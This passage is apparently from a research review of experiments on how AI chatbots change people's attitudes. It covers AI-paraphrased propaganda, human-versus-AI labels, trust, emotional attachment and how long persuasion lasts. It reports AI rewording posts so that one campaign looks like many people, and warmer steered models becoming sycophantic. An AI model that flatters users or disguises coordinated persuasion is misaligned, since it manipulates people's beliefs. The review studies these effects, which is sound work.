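An experiment could tell these apart by giving half the participants suggestions that contain reasons and the other half bare assertions of the same length. Within each half, some could insert the suggestions into their posts and others could only read them. If the reasons matter, bare assertions should have less effect whether or not people can insert them. If people infer their views from their own writing, the effect should shrink when they can only read, even if the reasons are good. If familiarity with a conclusion is enough,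 neither change should matter much. Participants who can only read may still borrow an idea and phrase it themselves, as some of the 30% may have done, so the researchers would have to search the posts for the assistant's ideas as well as its words.

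## Social proof and beliefs about the speaker

Someone who repeatedly encounters an opinion may come to think that many people hold it, and may adopt it for that reason. This effect is hard to separate from trust in the speaker. When the AI in the city-centre charge study says that most residents of other cities support the charge, a participant who distrusts the AI will probably doubt that they do. Researchers can separate the two by varying how many people seem to agree while keeping the speaker the same, and by varying who seems to be speaking while keeping the message the same.

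### Copied and paraphrased propaganda

Influence campaigns often post one message from many accounts, a tactic called copypasta. Readers who notice the identical wording may realise that the posts all come from a single author. An AI can reword the message for every account, so the posts look like the opinions of separate people. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording makes a campaign more effective.

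The study used copied posts from two Twitter campaigns in 2020. One claimed that the US presidential election had been stolen, and the other that an elite was using Covid-19 for profit and power. ChatGPT rewrote the posts using as few of the original words as possible. 1,200 US adults read a page of posts about each campaign. About a third saw copied posts, a third paraphrased posts and the rest control posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. Participants rated belief on a six-point scale. The table shows the effects compared with the control group, with 95% intervals.

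| Outcome | Copied posts | Paraphrased posts |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus on the campaign's broad claim | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) |
| Belief in the exact claim shown | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) |
| Belief in the broad claim | +0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | +0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

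Paraphrased posts reliably raised perceived consensus and copied posts did not do so reliably. But the difference between the two was 0.53 points, with an interval from −0.96 to 2.02, so copying may have worked just as well. Rewording didn't hide the posts' intent to persuade either. Participants rated that intent 5.1 out of 6 when the wording was identical and 5.2 when it varied.

Neither kind of repetition reliably changed belief in the sample as a whole. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, though the interval (0.005 to 0.60) barely excludes zero. Republicans in the control group already found the claims more credible, with an average rating of 3.9 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.0 for Democrats. Repetition affects belief most when people are unsure, and 3.9 is much closer to unsure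 than 2.0.

The experiment may also have missed some change in belief. Participants rated only repeated claims about one campaign at a time, and repetition has less effect when people have no new claims to compare with the familiar ones.

### Measuring consensus apart from belief

Dash and colleagues found that the posts raised perceived consensus without changing most participants' beliefs. People can think an opinion is popular and still reject it, so asking only about belief would have missed the effect on perceived consensus, and asking only about consensus might have led the researchers to assume that belief rose too.

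Repetition makes separate measurement more important because it can raise perceived consensus without any sign that other people agree. Dash and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a statement was more widely believed because they had read it before. In one, a single source repeating itself raised perceived consensus about as much as several sources making the same point. So if the AI mentions cleaner air thirty times and a participant becomes surer of it, familiarity may have made the claim feel true or made her think everyone knows it.

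People's attitudes can also affect their estimates of consensus, since they tend to assume that others share their views. If the AI convinces a participant with good evidence, she may then raise her estimate of how many residents support the charge, and a researcher could mistake this effect of her attitude change for its cause. Dash and colleagues asked about truth before consensus, which makes this more likely. It can't easily explain their main result, though, because belief in the whole sample barely moved.

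In the charge study, researchers could ask participants what percentage of their city's residents support the charge. Suppose the persuasive chat raises this estimate by 10 points, and a separate experiment that shows people polls with randomly chosen figures finds that a 10-point higher figure raises support by 1 point. Social proof would then account for about 1 of the 6 points. This assumes that people react to a majority they inferred from a chat as they do to one in a poll, and that those whose estimates rise most are not unusually sensitive to majorities.

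Using multiple AI-written accounts allows a cleaner comparison. Some participants could read ten posts from one account, while others read the same ten posts from ten accounts. The arguments, wording and amount of repetition would be identical, so any difference in attitude between the groups would come from how many people seemed to be speaking.

### A second agent that gives way

The apparent agreement can also come from an AI. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan talked with an AI that urged them to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, a second AI agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions it said in the third of five turns that it was convinced, and in another it kept expressing doubts. Some participants first had a five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

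Participants rated their eating habits before the conversation and their intentions afterwards, both from 1 to 5. The differences Sasaki and Inaba report between conditions imply these effects, compared with talking to the persuader alone:

| Second agent | Chatted with the participant beforehand | Effect on attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way | Yes | +0.27 |
| Gave way | No | −0.16 |
| Stayed doubtful | Yes | −0.36 |

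Only the −0.36 differs significantly from zero. People were much more persuaded beside an agent that gave way than beside one that held out, but more than half of that difference came from the doubtful agent reducing persuasion. Having an agent that gave way was not reliably more persuasive than having no second agent. Without the friendly chat beforehand, it did slightly worse, so the higher figure depends partly on rapport.

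Sasaki and Inaba also found that participants' acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave way. Some of this rise was recovery, because Yuu's earlier doubts had kept their acceptance below that of people who talked to the persuader alone. Participants gave these ratings after the whole conversation. They had also practised by judging whether an agent had accepted a persuasive message, and this may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for.

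Even a clear effect would not necessarily be conformity, because participants may have weighed Yuu's remarks as reasons. When Yuu gave way, it said, for example, that small adjustments made the task feel easier, and when it held out, it raised objections. To isolate conformity, an agent would have to say it was convinced without saying why.

Earlier experiments on conformity to machines have had mixed results. Several adapted Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. Sasaki and Inaba cite one version with robots that found no conformity, another in which people did follow a group of robots, and a third in which children conformed while adults tended to resist. They also cite a study in which participants who faced more persuaders felt more alienated and agreed less often.

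### The same AI under two labels

Label experiments test how beliefs about the speaker affect attitude change. The same AI holds every conversation, but the researchers tell some participants that it is an AI and others that it is a person. The two groups don't read exactly the same text, because the AI responds to what people write and people may write differently to a machine. Even so, the initial cause of any difference in attitude change is what participants believed about the speaker.

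*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no significant difference due to the label. The researchers support this with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model without labels by about 518,000 to 1. But the rival model had six extra terms, for the label, the AI's tone, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If all six contributed equally, the factor for each would be only about 9. The same regression estimated the difference between conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs to within about 2.4 points. If its estimate for the label was about as precise, the study could have missed a true difference of 3 points, when the conversations lowered belief by only 5 to 10 points.

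Many participants may also not have believed the label. The researchers called the supposedly human partner an "expert" without saying that the expert was human. In their final comments, 45% of that group clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI reduced belief more when it was presented as a human, although they had expected the AI label to work better. Their 554 participants, from the US and the UK, disliked the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. About two thirds of them debated the theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers presented either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist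 or a social worker in training. The rest, a control group, talked with the AI about their experiences with the fire department. Belief fell by 7 points under the AI label and by 13 under the human labels, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2).

That difference may be overstated. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, for doubting that they were talking to a person. They could not remove equally suspicious people from the AI-label group, because that group was not deceived. Including the 87 would cut the difference to about 4 points if they would have moved by 7 points, like people who knew they were talking to an AI, and to less than 2 if they would not have moved at all. The people removed and the people kept had started with similar levels of belief, but someone who sees through a deception may also be harder to persuade.

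In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants who held false or unsupported political beliefs, such as that fraud was widespread in the 2020 election, talked with ChatGPT, which the researchers presented as a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT itself. Belief fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants reversed their position. Thinking the speaker was a human expert increased the change, but thinking it was ChatGPT did not.

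### Arguing back

Only one of these research projects found that people were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI chatbot and others with another participant, but an AI argued against their view in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

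Tomaino explains this by counter-arguing, which means producing objections to a message. Defending an opinion makes people think of reasons for it, which strengthens it. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it had no genuine opinion or that its position was hard-coded. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it. The label changed how open people thought the speaker was, which affected how much they argued and, in turn, their attitudes.

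Tomaino describes experiments that test this explanation by changing the conditions for arguing. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer. Regressing attitude change on the number of objections would be a poor test, because people with firm opinions object more and change less whoever they talk to.

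Each of these changes may have side effects. An AI that can be persuaded might seem less sure of its facts, and people trying to persuade have a personal stake in not giving in. But a one-way message has neither side effect, and all three results fit the same explanation. The one-way result also suggests that unspoken objections matter less than spoken ones, since readers can still object silently.

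It remains unclear whether the extra attitude change is argument-driven. People who stop arguing may listen more carefully, which gives the AI's reasons more effect, or they may agree without weighing the reasons. Researchers could test this by crossing the AI or human label with strong and weak arguments, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did with a speaker's expertise. If people listen more carefully to an AI, the difference in effect between strong and weak arguments should be at least as large under the AI label as under the human one. If they agree without weighing the reasons, the difference should be smaller under the AI label.

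In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied counter-arguing by making people more suspicious of the AI. Their 2,144 US participants each held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the view most academic economists hold. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, with a politician from that party.

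Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 after the strongest warning, a loss of 28% (16% to 40%). The partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a general notice that AI models have biases, so the loss came from the suggestion that the AI was biased toward the other side. A 28% loss in the charge study would be about 1.7 of the 6 points. But this doesn't mean that trust normally accounts for 28% of an AI's effect, because most people in the group without a warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and the warnings may have created distrust that an ordinary user doesn't have.

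DiGiuseppe and Robison then had an AI compare the participants' side of the transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative of each pair. After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more, but were not clearly more dismissive. This is Tomaino's pattern in reverse, with more arguing and less persuasion. It is uncertain which came first, however, because people the AI has failed to convince also have more to object to.

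### Why the label experiments disagree

| Experiments | Topic | The supposed person | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | An expert | No reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |
| Goel | False political beliefs | An expert or a layperson | Human expert |
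| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |

An expert has more authority than another participant, which may make up for any extra arguing that a human partner provokes. This could explain why Goel's expert did well and why the expert in the PNAS Nexus experiment did about as well as the AI. But it doesn't explain why the students and trainees in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, who had no special expertise on Covid-19, did better than the AI. They may have seemed impartial. Participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. However, people may have rated their partner as neutral because they had changed their minds.

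Prior commitment may matter more. The conspiracy experiments included only people who were fairly confident in their belief, and participants explained the belief in writing before the conversation. Many of them had probably defended it for years. Someone who already has reasons for a belief can resist an AI without arguing back, so a label that discourages arguing would make little difference. Few people have long-held reasons for exercising in the morning, and if they don't think of any during the conversation, they have little to weigh against the AI's reasons.

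The topics also differ in what a participant could learn from knowing who the speaker is. A question about Covid-19 has a right answer that a careful journalist or a well-trained AI might know. Nobody is an expert on whether another person should prefer mornings, so beliefs about the speaker's competence have less influence on that topic, and how much people argue may matter more.

Some of the disagreement could come from how the researchers measured counter-arguing. Tomaino and Jung counted signs of it in what people wrote, including explicit disagreement, negations, words such as "but" and "however", and statements defending a position. The researchers in the PNAS Nexus experiment also analysed the text, and found no significant difference in words that connect arguments. But a word such as "because" can introduce agreement as easily as an objection, so their measure could miss a real difference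 in counter-arguing. Ballot and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked for flaws or thought of ways in which they disagreed. This can capture silent objections, but only if people remember them and are willing to admit them. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.06), and the small difference seems to have been towards more objections to the AI.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the experiments. Ballot and colleagues think disappointing experiences and bad publicity had made people warier of AI by the time they collected their data, especially about health. If so, a label effect measures public opinion at one moment, and researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every year to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the topic.

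One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would recruit people with strong and weak opinions on the same question and tell each person at random that their partner is an AI, a layperson or an expert. They would count the objections in the transcripts and ask participants about any they kept to themselves. If prior commitment explains the disagreement, the AI label should be the most persuasive only among people with weak opinions.

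People can also dismiss an AI without arguing. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 US adults made a choice in a hypothetical personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. When an AI then challenged their reasoning, their confidence did not fall significantly, though they saw the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions. This may not contradict Tomaino's findings, because the participants received a single response rather than debating the AI, much like the one-way message that removed the AI's advantage in his experiments. The study also never labelled the challenge as coming from a person, so it can't show whether people would have given it more weight if it had.

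### When following others is reasonable

Following a majority or an expert can be a reasoned choice. If most residents of a city with a charge support it, they may know something about living with it that a newcomer does not. Ballot and colleagues mention a theory that people who care about a topic use information about the speaker as well as the arguments, to judge more accurately. On that theory, a label effect could be a sign of more thought.

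A majority's view should count for more when its members reached it independently. Suppose a participant thinks it 50% likely that the charge cut traffic elsewhere. Someone then tells her that it did, and this person is 60% likely to say so if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If three such people tell her so and each judged independently, her odds rise to 1.5³, or about 3.4, a probability of 77%. If all three are repeating one author, the probability stays at 60%. AI paraphrasing makes repeated messages look independent, so a reasonable reader who doesn't know about it will give them too much weight.

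To tell reasonable deference from conformity, a study must measure whether people follow a source more when it is more often right. Label experiments can't measure this because the AI is equally accurate under both labels. A preference for the journalist may be sensible if journalists are generally reliable, but in Ballot and colleagues' experiment there was no journalist. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings lowered trust in an AI whose accuracy had not changed. Participants' caution was reasonable given what they had just read, but it left them further from the economists' view.

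IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments, not yet peer reviewed, on six questions about small details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants working alone answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those with access to the AI. Those with access were also much less willing to admit that they didn't know. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of questions, compared with 36% for participants working alone. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more cautious but did not remove the effect.

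Participants trusted the AI too much on these questions. But because its advice was almost always wrong, the experiments can't show whether they would have trusted it more where it was right. Testing whether trust tracks accuracy requires sources that differ in accuracy and a fair chance for participants to notice the difference. In the charge study, the researchers could use factual questions with known answers, such as whether traffic fell in a particular city, because attitudes to the charge itself can't be marked right or wrong.

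Participants would first watch several advisers answer ten yes-or-no questions and learn which answers were right. They would then rate a new claim before and after hearing what one adviser, or a group, says about it. In one condition, ten people would repeat the view of an inaccurate adviser, and participants would know that they had copied it. The average movement towards the advice, on a 0 to 100 scale, might be:

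| What participants respond to | One adviser, right 9 times in 10 | One adviser, right 5 times in 10 | Ten people copying an adviser who is right 5 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of people | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The researchers should also ask participants how often they think each adviser is right. Someone who knows that the ten people are copying an unreliable adviser and follows them anyway is conforming. Someone who follows them because she misremembers the adviser's record is mistaken about the evidence, and a clearer record might correct her. Someone who follows the accurate adviser because of the record has weighed evidence about the source, so her change is argument-driven even if she never examined the case for the charge.

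## Emotional attachment to the AI

People may also adopt an AI's view because they have grown fond of the AI, even though their fondness isn't evidence for the view. An attached participant in the city-centre charge study might object less, since people avoid arguing with friends. In Tomaino's experiments, people who argued less with an AI changed their minds more. She might also want to agree with the AI, and adopt its view before hearing the arguments for it. She might also talk to the AI more often and for longer.

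Longer use can cause both argument-driven and exposure-driven change, because the user hears more arguments as well as more repetition. If she weighs the arguments, any resulting change is argument-driven, even though she would never have heard them without her attachment to the AI. Attachment can also keep attitudes from changing, because a companion that agrees with everything its user says will mostly strengthen the views she already has.

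### Liking a conversation and forming a bond

Enjoying a short chat with an AI is different from missing the AI when it is gone, and researchers measure the two differently. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked people how enjoyable a six-minute chat had been. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people through four weeks of chats, so they could also ask about any bond they felt with the AI.

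| What researchers measure | How they measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (Walter) | Rating from "not enjoyable" to "very enjoyable", 0 to 100 | After one chat |
| Appeal (Kirk and colleagues) | Ratings from "dislike" to "like" and from "boring" to "engaging", 0 to 100 | After every chat |
| Separation distress (Kirk and colleagues) | Agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", 0 to 100 | Weekly |
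| Closeness (Kirk and colleagues) | Choice among seven drawings of overlapping circles | Weekly |
| Farewell (Kirk and colleagues) | Choice to spend extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the AI | At the end |

Liking and attachment can move in opposite directions. Over the four weeks, 23% of Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder about the conversations ending while coming to find the AI less likeable and engaging. Ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood after a single chat, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders, are therefore weak evidence of attachment.

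### Two experiments on Ukraine and immigration

Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, tested whether a chatbot could reduce political polarisation. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated on a seven-point scale how much the US should support Ukraine. He left out people who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. The others chatted with a version of GPT-4o that either argued for the middle option, using a list of fact-checked arguments, or reinforced their existing view. Walter told both versions that participants "must like you".

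The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the reinforcing one did, and a significant difference remained a month later. About 33% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot moved towards the middle, compared with 9% of those who talked to the reinforcing one. Yet the persuading chatbot's participants enjoyed the chat less, trusted the chatbot less and felt that it had addressed their concerns less. They also reported hearing more that was new to them.

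These comparisons between randomised groups are evidence against enjoyment as the cause. If enjoyment makes people more willing to agree, the less enjoyable chatbot should have persuaded less. The same reasoning applies to trust, which Walter includes among the causes of persuasion. Trust may explain why some participants changed their attitudes more than others, but participants trusted the persuading chatbot less, so trust is unlikely to explain its advantage.

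In the second experiment, in August 2025, 838 Americans considered whether to admit fewer immigrants. They talked with the AI, talked with a person who could earn $1 for persuading them, or read the arguments as a text. They enjoyed the AI most and the text least, but the distance of their views from the middle fell by 0.14 points with the AI, 0.10 with the person and 0.24 with the text. The differences between the three groups were not significant. The experiment had no control group, and because Walter had again excluded people who began in the middle, some of the movement may be regression to the mean.

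To explain the results, Walter regressed each participant's movement towards the middle on five ratings they gave after the conversation or text. The table shows the movement associated with a 10-point higher rating, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Rating | Movement towards the middle (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Learned something new | 0.027 (0.008 to 0.045) |
| Reinterpreted what they already knew | 0.056 (0.034 to 0.078) |
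| Trusted the source | 0.051 (0.026 to 0.076) |
| Enjoyed it | 0.009 (−0.014 to 0.032) |
| Felt their concerns were addressed | −0.020 (−0.040 to 0.000) |

Walter concludes that learning and trust drive persuasion but enjoyment does not, and warns that the analysis is correlational. The analysis relies on sequential ignorability and assumes that the ratings are causes of the attitude change. That causal assumption is doubtful for reinterpretation, because a participant who says that a conversation changed how she interprets the facts is nearly saying that it persuaded her.

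The evidence against enjoyment is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The interval for enjoyment extends to 0.032, above the estimate for learning. The regression holds trust constant, so if people trust a chatbot more because they enjoy its company, the enjoyment coefficient excludes the effect of that added trust.

The direction of the association with learning is also uncertain. In another of Walter's regressions, the association is the same size but reversed, so people who score higher on the learning measure end further from the middle. The reason may be how the answers were coded. The first experiment asked how much of the information people already knew, and using that answer without reversing it would flip the sign. If the reason is something else, the case for learning loses much of its support.

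Walter also found that, in the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with 0.10 points less attitude change, which seems to contradict the finding that more claims persuade more. But stubborn participants may have heard more arguments, because the chatbot in the first experiment had instructions to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced.

Six minutes is too short for a bond to form, so Walter's experiments provide evidence about liking but don't show what attachment would do.

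### Trials that make a chatbot warmer

Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, which might produce attachment. This behaviour included joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user. They controlled it with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers applied to the internal activity of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style, models given only written instructions changed much more than steered ones.

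The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of five versions of an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one session.

Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised separation distress by 6.0 points out of 100 and the sense of being understood by 10.3. They also shifted people's view of the AI 14.5 points from tool towards friend. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm AI rather than the warmest. The warmer versions' lead on engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth as the novelty wore off.

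At the end, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the AI. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warmer and colder versions, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest AI.

Other longitudinal trials have varied different features:

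- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people for four weeks. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both this and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.
- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The AI remembered earlier sessions, knew the person's answers to a survey, or had no personal information. Closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation.
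- In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 US adults were assigned to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 sessions of personal advice over three weeks. The outcomes included feeling understood by the AI and preferring its advice to that of other people.

None of these trials has reported whether a warmer chatbot changes political or moral attitudes more than a colder one. Kirk and colleagues collected suitable data but left their analysis of influence to a separate manuscript. Participants in the policy conversations rated their support for a position before and after the AI argued for it. Weekly conversations also covered moral dilemmas and donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* does not test this either, because its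 conditions differed in the direction of the persuasion, not in the chatbot's warmth.

The closest result concerns beliefs about AI itself. After a month, people who had talked with the warmer versions believed more strongly, by 4.9 points, that AI is actually conscious. This difference did not appear after a single session. But the warmer versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, which some participants may have taken as evidence, so attachment may not have caused the change.

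### The overlap between attachment and use

Without such trials, researchers have to compare people who became attached on their own with people who didn't. The attached people usually also use the chatbot more, as in a survey cited in *The User-In-Context Framework*. Attachment could lead to more use, more use could lead to attachment, or loneliness could lead to both.

Suppose that over a year, attached users spend five hours talking with an AI about the city-centre charge and other users spend two. Each hour raises support for the charge by 1 point for everyone, and attachment has no effect of its own. Attached users' support will still rise 3 points more, and a survey would show a strong link between attachment and attitude change.

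Researchers could compare attached and unattached people who had spent the same number of hours, and in this example the 3 points would correctly disappear. But if attachment caused the three extra hours, the comparison would remove a real effect of attachment, the part that works through use. Attachment and use can also increase each other, as when Monday's conversation strengthens the bond and the bond leads to a longer conversation on Tuesday. Total hours are then both a cause and a result of attachment, so it is wrong either to include them in a regression or to leave them out.

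Following the same people over time helps only a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who never formed a bond are probably more likely to stop, so those who remain tend to be the most attached and the heaviest users. The researchers corrected statistically for survey dropout but could not randomise who became attached.

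Heavy use doesn't require an emotional bond either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Equal arguments and equal minutes

Fixed sessions, like those in Kirk and colleagues' trial, keep the time people spend with the AI roughly equal. Researchers can also keep the arguments the same. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an AI used the same pre-written arguments with all 407 participants, who were deciding on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. The AI argued against the experts' recommendation. It was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not explain things in terms of the participant's work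 or hobbies. The neutral AI without such explanations was the most persuasive. Warmth alone lowered persuasion and had no indirect effect through trust. Warmth here meant greetings, praise and emojis in one short chat, which some people may find insincere. The study shows how to hold arguments constant, but it doesn't show how an emotional bond would affect persuasion.

A study of the charge could combine the two methods. For three weeks, participants would talk about everyday matters with either a warm or a neutral AI, for ten minutes a day by the clock, and the AI would never mention the charge. In the fourth week, everybody would get the same scripted case for it, with the same claims, tone and length. Half would hear the case from the AI they knew and half from an unfamiliar one with a different name. The effects, compared with a final chat about gardening, might be:

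| Previous three weeks | Case from their own AI | Case from an unfamiliar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm AI | 9 | 6 |
| Neutral AI | 6 | 6 |

Here the bond adds 3 points. The number of arguments and the time spent can't explain this difference, because both were the same for everyone. A general softening towards AI can't explain it either, because that would also have raised the effect of the unfamiliar AI. Giving some participants weak arguments in the final week, as in the test proposed for the AI and human labels, would show whether people agreed out of attachment or because they listened more carefully to an AI they liked.

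With a standard deviation of 21.5 points, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3 points, though adjusting for earlier ratings would reduce this number. The real effect could be much smaller, because warmth changes attachment only modestly. If every 10 points of separation distress made the AI 1 point more persuasive, the 6-point difference that Kirk and colleagues produced would add only 0.6 points.

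Researchers would also need to check the warm AI for side effects. Kirk and colleagues found that steering their model from coldest to warmest raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 37% to 89%, over a slightly wider range than they used in the trial. Among versions without memory, participants also thought the warmer ones were more personalised. After an AI has agreed with someone for three weeks, she may trust its judgement more as well as feel affection for it.

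Four weeks with an assigned chatbot may not produce the attachment people feel to a companion they chose and have talked to for years. Researchers can't randomise that history, but they could recruit such people and randomise whether their own companion or an unfamiliar AI makes the scripted case. Any difference between the two groups would reflect trust and familiarity as well as affection. The researchers would also be using a relationship people value to change their politics, so they would need consent beforehand, and asking for it might put participants on guard.

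## Whether lasting change reveals its cause

Researchers who follow people for weeks, as in the trials of warmer chatbots, can also see how much of an attitude change lasts. Petty and Cacioppo argued that attitudes last longer, resist attack better and predict behaviour better when people form them by thinking carefully about a message. If so, researchers could infer the cause of a change from how long it lasts, using a second survey and no record of the conversation. A participant who still supports the city-centre charge six months after her chat probably weighed the arguments, and one whose support vanished within a week probably responded to something else.

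Some researchers already reason this way. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that talking with an AI made participants readier to accept that their opinions might be wrong. The gain was as large after 14 days as at first, which the researchers considered consistent with more than a passing reaction. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) proposes that persuasion usually fades because people think too little about the message, and that conversation should make it last because people have to put their thoughts into words and answer objections.

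The theory says that careful thought makes attitudes last. The inference also requires that exposure-driven change rarely lasts, which is a separate claim. Let a be the proportion of the original change that was argument-driven, rₐ the share of argument-driven change that survives until the follow-up, and rₑ the share of exposure-driven change that survives. The surviving share of the whole change is then

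R = a × rₐ + (1 − a) × rₑ

which gives a = (R − rₑ) / (rₐ − rₑ).

Suppose the 6-point change in the charge study shrinks to 2 points after a month, so that R is 33%. If argument-driven change keeps 40% of its size and exposure-driven change keeps 20%, two thirds of the original change came from arguments. If exposure-driven change keeps 30%, only one third did. Researchers would therefore need to know quite precisely how much of each kind of change lasts, for the same topic and the same kind of people. They would also need more than 500 people in each group, because at that size the margin of error on the remaining 2 points is about 2.7 points, and R could be anything from zero to 78%.

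### What remains after weeks and months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked with AI systems, debaters, canvassers and ordinary people in their persuasion contest. Of these, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversation (median ten). Immediately after the conversations, the AI had moved this group's ratings by 12.9 points and the human persuaders by 7.3. At the follow-up, the AI's effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the humans' was 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', but the data don't establish that these shares differ. If 14% of the humans' effect had remained, it would be 1 point, well within the interval for their follow-up effect.

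Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's long, fast replies left people little time to object. If so, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. It does not seem to have done so, since the AI still led by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), a lead that would probably have disappeared if its effect had faded much faster. But similar fading does not show that people weighed the AI's claims. It would also occur if both kinds of persuader had relied partly on the same cues, or if most attitude change of any kind disappears within ten months.

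The follow-up is better evidence against inattention and politeness. Participants who had answered carelessly or told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to give shifted answers months later. The follow-up was not preregistered, but people from the AI and human conditions returned at similar rates. By contrast, when participants in the fundraising contest received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

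Shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect survives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the gap between the persuasive and neutral chatbots grew slightly over two weeks, from 0.107 to 0.128 on the paper's index of persuasion. That comparison involved only about 50 people, and their scores after the neutral chatbot varied three times as much at the follow-up. The study of intellectual humility found no detectable decay, but its sample was small, and the interval for the change between the two measurements is wide enough to include a loss of almost half the effect.

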